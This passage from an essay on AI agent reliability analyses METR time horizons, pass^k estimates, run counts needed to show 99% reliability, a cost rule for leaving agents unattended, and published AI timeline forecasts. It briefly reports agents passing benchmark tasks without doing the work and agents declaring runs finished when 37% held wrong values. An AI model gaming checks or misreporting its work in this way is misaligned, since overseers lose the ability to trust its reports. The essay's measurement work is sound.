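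METR's 80% horizons, such as the 15 minutes for this model, are closer to a measure of average success than of success on typical tasks, because METR fits its curve to the runs on all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. Moss concluded that the horizons describe typical tasks and overstate average success by about a factor of ten, but accepted in the discussion below the post that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as one for typical tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon through the average, as the human completion time at which an agent's expected success on a randomly drawn task equals the chosen rate.

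That still leaves a large gap between METR's 15 minutes and Moss's 0.8 minutes, probably partly because of errors in the recorded human times. Moss's model treats these times as exact, so a badly timed task looks unusually hard or easy, and this extra spread lowers the horizon for average success. Moss expects the two meanings to differ less in a model that allows for such errors. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model, which handled tasks with estimated times separately, had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

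Average success is the right measure for someone who gives an agent many different tasks. But someone who wants to automate one job needs to know the agent's success rate on that job, which may be much higher or lower than the average for tasks of the same length.

### Succeeding every time

A user who gives an agent the same job every week needs it to succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of the same task all succeed (here k counts runs and is not the within-task shape). It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use tools and talk to users. Khanal and colleagues cite its result for GPT-4o, which had a 61% chance of succeeding in one run but only a 25% chance of succeeding in eight runs out of eight.

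GPT-4o succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of tasks because it could do some tasks almost every time. If every task had had a 61% chance of success in each run, the rate would have been only 2%. Tran-Truong and Le prove in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) that if runs share conditions such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k (the rate of success in all k runs) is at least as high as the single-run rate raised to the power k. They suggest treating a gap between the two as a warning that repeated runs are not independent samples.

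Researchers can estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, without running it in separate groups of k. If c of the runs succeeded, the estimate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. With six successes in eight runs and a k of 4, this is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, which is too high on average because lucky samples raise the fourth power more than unlucky ones lower it. The paper's estimate is valid only if no run changes the conditions for the next. An agent that deletes a shared file in its first run could spoil all the others.

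METR's data follow the same pattern. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

This is why requiring several successes shortens the horizon less than one might expect. In Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 preprint, *The reliability gap*, requiring four successes in four runs made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, as Zhao reports. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult, a 50% chance of four successes would require an 84% success rate per run, and on a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the horizon would be eight times shorter.

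Applied to a 27-hour horizon, the measured ratio would give a horizon of about 11 to 12 hours for four successes in four runs. In Zhao's model of repeated runs, each further fourfold increase in the number of runs shortens the horizon by the same factor. The horizon for 64 successes in a row would therefore be about a thirteenth of 27 hours, or roughly two hours. This means an agent that averages 99% only on tasks of five minutes or less might still complete about half of all two-hour tasks almost every time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since METR usually runs each task about eight times.

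To benefit from this, users would have to know which two-hour tasks the agent can do reliably. The agent's stated confidence may not help them much. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but that their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has improved only on some benchmarks.

The tracker also reports a substantial gap for all models between pass^k and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Such a gap appears whenever an agent solves a task only some of the time, so its size is more informative than its existence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. METR's horizons can lengthen without an improvement in reliability if models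 solve more tasks but remain just as erratic on the others.

### What a direct measurement would take

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the number is 2,995. The required number of runs is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

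One failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. An agent also has to be considerably more than 99% reliable to have a good chance of passing. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would do so 74% of the time.

By this standard, an agent that succeeds in all eight of its runs at a task in METR's data could still have a failure rate as high as 31%.

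For a 99% horizon in METR's sense, the 300 runs would have to be on different tasks of about the same length. Running 38 tasks eight times each gives 304 runs, but if all eight runs of a task always have the same outcome, they provide only as much information as 38 runs. Even if all 304 runs succeeded, the failure rate on new tasks of that length could be as high as 7.6%. METR's whole suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to 30 hours, and many were close variants of one another.

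Timing one successful human attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, almost as much as all the human attempts behind METR's first horizons. If the 99% horizon is only a few minutes, the timing would take much less time, but METR considers very short tasks harder to design and to time reliably. It gives these difficulties and the number of tasks needed as reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

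METR also warns that broken tasks would distort the result. If 1% of tasks are impossible to pass because of a faulty description or test, a perfect agent scores 99% and has only a 5% chance of passing all of 299 different tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily pass without doing the work.

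Tests that accept wrong results make an agent look more reliable than it is. If a test misses half of an agent's failures, 300 recorded successes show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%. Reviewing only the recorded failures would overstate the agent's reliability further, because researchers would correct only the test errors that count against it. They would need to check a sample of the recorded successes as well.

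## When could agents work unattended?

People can already leave AI agents unattended on tasks where a failure does little harm or a test catches it in time. If METR's current trend continues, agents would complete 40-hour tasks with 99% reliability sometime between late 2028 and early 2030, depending on which success curve one extends. Those dates apply only to tasks like METR's. Agents do much worse on AI companies' own work, according to figures the companies have released.

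### A rule for leaving an agent alone

Work is unattended if nobody follows the run or reviews the result before it takes effect. A simple rule is to leave the agent alone when

q × L < S,

where q is the chance of a failure that nobody detects in time, L is the cost of such a failure and S is the cost of supervision. The chance q is the agent's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that automatic tests miss.

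Suppose a task would take a person 40 hours, and an expert paid $100 an hour needs four hours to supervise an agent doing it, so S is $400. In a cheap, reversible case, the agent rewrites an internal tool on a copy of the code. If the result is wrong, a developer deletes the copy and starts again, at a cost of $600. Supervision is worth paying for only if q is above 400/600, or 67%, so an agent that succeeds more than a third of the time can work alone. An agent with a 27-hour horizon already meets that standard, since it has a 36 to 42% chance of completing a 40-hour task according to the three curves from the previous section.

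Failure is costly and irreversible when the agent's task is to move a company's customer records to a new database and delete the old one. If an undetected failure costs $40,000, its probability, q, has to be below 1%. Without automatic tests to catch failures, the agent would have to succeed more than 99% of the time.

Changing the job can help as much as improving the agent. If a test before the deletion catches 90% of failures, the agent needs to succeed only 90% of the time. If the company keeps the old database for a month, it can undo most failures, and L may fall to little more than the cost of repeating the work.

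The rule assumes that supervision would prevent the loss. A reviewer who catches only half the failures prevents half the loss, so supervision is worthwhile only if q × L / 2 is greater than S. If the reviewer catches too few failures, the rule favours letting even a dangerous agent work unattended. In that case a person should do the work instead.

### From a horizon to a date

Turning a horizon into a date takes a required success rate, a curve, a doubling time and a target length. The curve converts the 50% horizon into the horizon at the required success rate, H. If the target length is T and horizons double every D months, the wait is

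D × log₂(T/H) months.

The best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new checkable tasks from Kinniment and colleagues, who estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If success rates follow a log-logistic curve with a slope (β) of 0.8, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes. The 99% horizon would have to grow about 460-fold to reach 40 hours, which would take 8.9 doublings, or 32 months at that rate.

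| Curve | 99% horizon now | Growth needed | Doublings | Wait (months) | 50% horizon by then (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 minutes | 100-fold | 6.7 | 24 | 2,800 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 5 minutes | 460-fold | 8.9 | 32 | 12,500 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 84 seconds | 1,700-fold | 10.7 | 39 | 46,400 |

Counting from November 2026, the three dates are November 2028, July 2029 and February 2030. The last column shows how far the trend would have to continue. On the Weibull curve, agents would complete 99% of 40-hour tasks only once they could complete half of the tasks that take a person 23 working years.

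The required success rate affects the date even more than the curve does. The next table gives the wait in months for a 40-hour task.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 90% | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| 99% | 24 | 32 | 39 |
| 99.9% | 36 | 47 | 59 |

In the database example, the test that catches 90% of failures would therefore halve the wait, as long as it doesn't miss the errors the agent tends to make.

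### What the dates assume

An error in the starting horizon changes the dates little, because horizons grow quickly. If all human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates would move by about four months. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would delay the dates by about two months. The same curves raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would bring the dates for 80% reliability forward by one doubling time.

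The doubling time matters much more. At the seven-month pace that Kwa and colleagues measured up to early 2025, the waits for 99% would be 47, 62 and 75 months instead of 24, 32 and 39.

The calculation also assumes that each curve keeps its shape as models improve. If the log-logistic slope rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the wait would shorten from 32 months to 29. If it fell to 0.6, the wait would lengthen to 42 months. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports small gains in reliability, which is some reason to doubt that the curves will keep their shape. If agents also failed one task in 200 regardless of length, the wait on the log-logistic curve would be 36 months.

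No data yet exist to test the assumption that the trend continues at such lengths. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its early-2026 suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty, so the later doublings could be much easier or harder than the earlier ones.

The 99% is also an average over many tasks, so an agent may do one 40-hour job reliably long before these dates and still fail at another long after them.

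### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts use a stated success rate. METR's original announcement did so at least implicitly, by extending the trend in 50% horizons. METR predicted that in under a decade, agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. It added that the prediction would hold even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, an error that shifts the date by about two years at a seven-month doubling time. But agents with a 50% horizon of several weeks would still fail half the tasks of that length, so the prediction doesn't establish when people could stop supervising them.

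The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to work out how much more capable an AI would have to be to reach the milestone. Its summer 2026 update described two serious weaknesses of this method. First, it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, forecasters disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

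The update therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. This method doesn't require choosing a success rate or a task length, but it relies partly on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, which the group thinks are probably too high.

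In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa deliberately leaves out time horizons. He considers them too poorly defined to settle whether their growth is speeding up, and the answer could move the AI Futures Project's forecast from 2028 to 2049. The 99% in the title is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, not a success rate.

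In Kwa's model, this share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. A rough calculation shows where 2032 comes from. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, and that each 20-fold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of automation by 2.7. Reaching 99% then takes 5.1 of these increases. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so each 20-fold increase takes about 14 months and all 5.1 take about six years. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up research and computing power growing more slowly later.

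Even this forecast doesn't predict unattended work, because people still do the remaining 1% and the model assumes that AI never takes it over completely. The model also leaves out task length and treats each task as either automated or not.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent of these forecasts and the most aggressive. It predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a company would be leaving its agents unattended on a very large scale, so the milestone requires high reliability, though its definition gives no figure.

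Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. They then extrapolated using several methods. Most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, and none of the main ones used METR's time horizons directly. A company's overall speed is closer to what they want to predict than a time horizon is, but it is a poor measure of any one agent's reliability, because agents can speed up research considerably even if people throw away many of their results.

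### How forecasts have done so far

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 would have brought it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast a longer horizon because growth seemed to have sped up.

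By March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and although the interval was wide (5.3 to 66 hours), ten months of progress were still to come. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's.

The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast that Cotra had abandoned and far below the revised one. It doesn't show which forecast was better, because METR changed the tasks between February and November. If the old and new tasks were on the same scale, growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate of 3.6. But the new tasks are harder and the 12-hour figure was probably too high, so the two figures don't give a reliable trend. The old tasks can't be used to compare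 the forecasts either, because early in the year METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described them as nearly saturated.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 does long tasks reliably. Of 19 tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths of over eight hours, it completed 14 at least once, but only four reliably.

Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, gave a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. METR's November doubling time still implies about tenfold growth per year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

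The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. In the summer it judged that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both revised their forecasts toward faster progress, but a forecast that moves by a year or more within three months is a weak basis for deciding when to stop supervising an agent.

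### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists five differences between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs, all of which METR has acknowledged. A program scores the tasks, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, the environment seldom changes by itself, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. The last difference matters most for unattended work. In the database example, a single wrong deletion causes the whole loss, whereas an agent in most of METR's tasks could notice the mistake and repair it.

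In METR's original study, no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the longer tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is out of date, but the gap between clean and messy tasks may remain. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on coding agents in the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A single time horizon doesn't show such differences between kinds of work.

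If success is 46% at around three hours, the 50% horizon for this work is roughly two hours, not 27. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI in September. A log-logistic curve through these two points has a slope of 0.6, and its 99% horizon is a few seconds. At METR's doubling time, agents would reach 99% success on 40-hour tasks of this kind after about 55 months, in mid-2031, compared with 32 months on METR's tasks. The two points come from different calculations, so this comparison shows only roughly how much the choice of tasks can matter.

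The success rate in such data also depends on which tasks people give to agents. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the measured 80% horizon would be far too short.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so a top score on benchmarks did not guarantee acceptable work.

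Work without quick feedback is a particular problem. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such mistakes don't produce an error message, so an agent working alone could build on them for days.

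An agent's report that it has finished is also a poor test. In the grid benchmark of Pakhomov and colleagues, 37% of the runs that agents declared finished contained a wrong value. If failures went undetected at that rate and supervision cost $400, the rule would permit unattended work only when a failure cost less than about $1,100.

The short turns in Anthropic's study of Claude Code are consistent with this. But turn length measures how long users let agents run, which may be shorter than the agents could manage. It depends on habit and how the product works, as well as on reliability.

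### The sceptics' best case

If the only difference were that agents have shorter horizons on real work, unattended work would be delayed, but not by very long. Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times between METR-style horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google would take 18 or 19 months to close at the current doubling time. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizons themselves are very different.

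The sceptics' case is stronger if horizons also grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, as Naam's OpenAI figures for June to October suggest. The gap would then widen over time, and no fixed correction would make the forecast accurate. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term growth rate, but they are evidence about real work, which is what matters here.

Witkin argues that METR's growth rate could also be too high. The people who did the tasks to time them were often working outside their speciality, and a specialist might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but a specialist needs only four hours for tasks recorded at 16. Progress from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would then be two doublings instead of four, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months.

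Witkin adds that almost two thirds of METR's main software tasks were public or had public solutions, so models may have memorised some answers. This seems less serious, because METR later found that leaving out public tasks changed most models' horizons very little. Witkin's conclusion that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the benchmark goes too far, because models that scored higher on it have generally been more capable elsewhere, and the growth rate of the horizons has held up in several reanalyses of the human completion times.

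### The optimists' best case

Optimists can point out that much useful work doesn't need 99% reliability, because it is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. That is at least 70 times as long as the 27 hours METR measured in November, but METR's new tasks were not limited to work of this kind. Cotra's examples of very long projects that agents have completed, though not perfectly, include a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run).

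With a thorough test suite, q can be low even if the agent often fails, and a failed attempt mainly wastes computing time. Agents could then work unattended on such projects long before the dates for 99%. But we can't infer much from their success about jobs for which nobody can write the tests in advance.

OpenAI also announced in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, the intern works under human direction, and being able to do some tasks that long is compatible with the 46% success rate on much shorter ones.

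In its November evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. METR thought the new model probably still could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Optimists expect the remaining gap to close quickly because AI now speeds up its own development. Extrapolations that assume a fixed doubling time leave out this effect.

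Agents may not need ever longer horizons either. Cotra points out that people rarely divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but routinely divide months-long projects. If all very long projects consist of pieces that take a week or two, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some planning the work and others doing the pieces. The target length in the date calculation would then stop growing at about 80 hours, only one doubling beyond 40.

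Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding parts of it that no written plan captures. A person might need two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding. An agent would have to do that planning reliably too, and a mistake in the plan could go unnoticed until the finished pieces failed to fit together.
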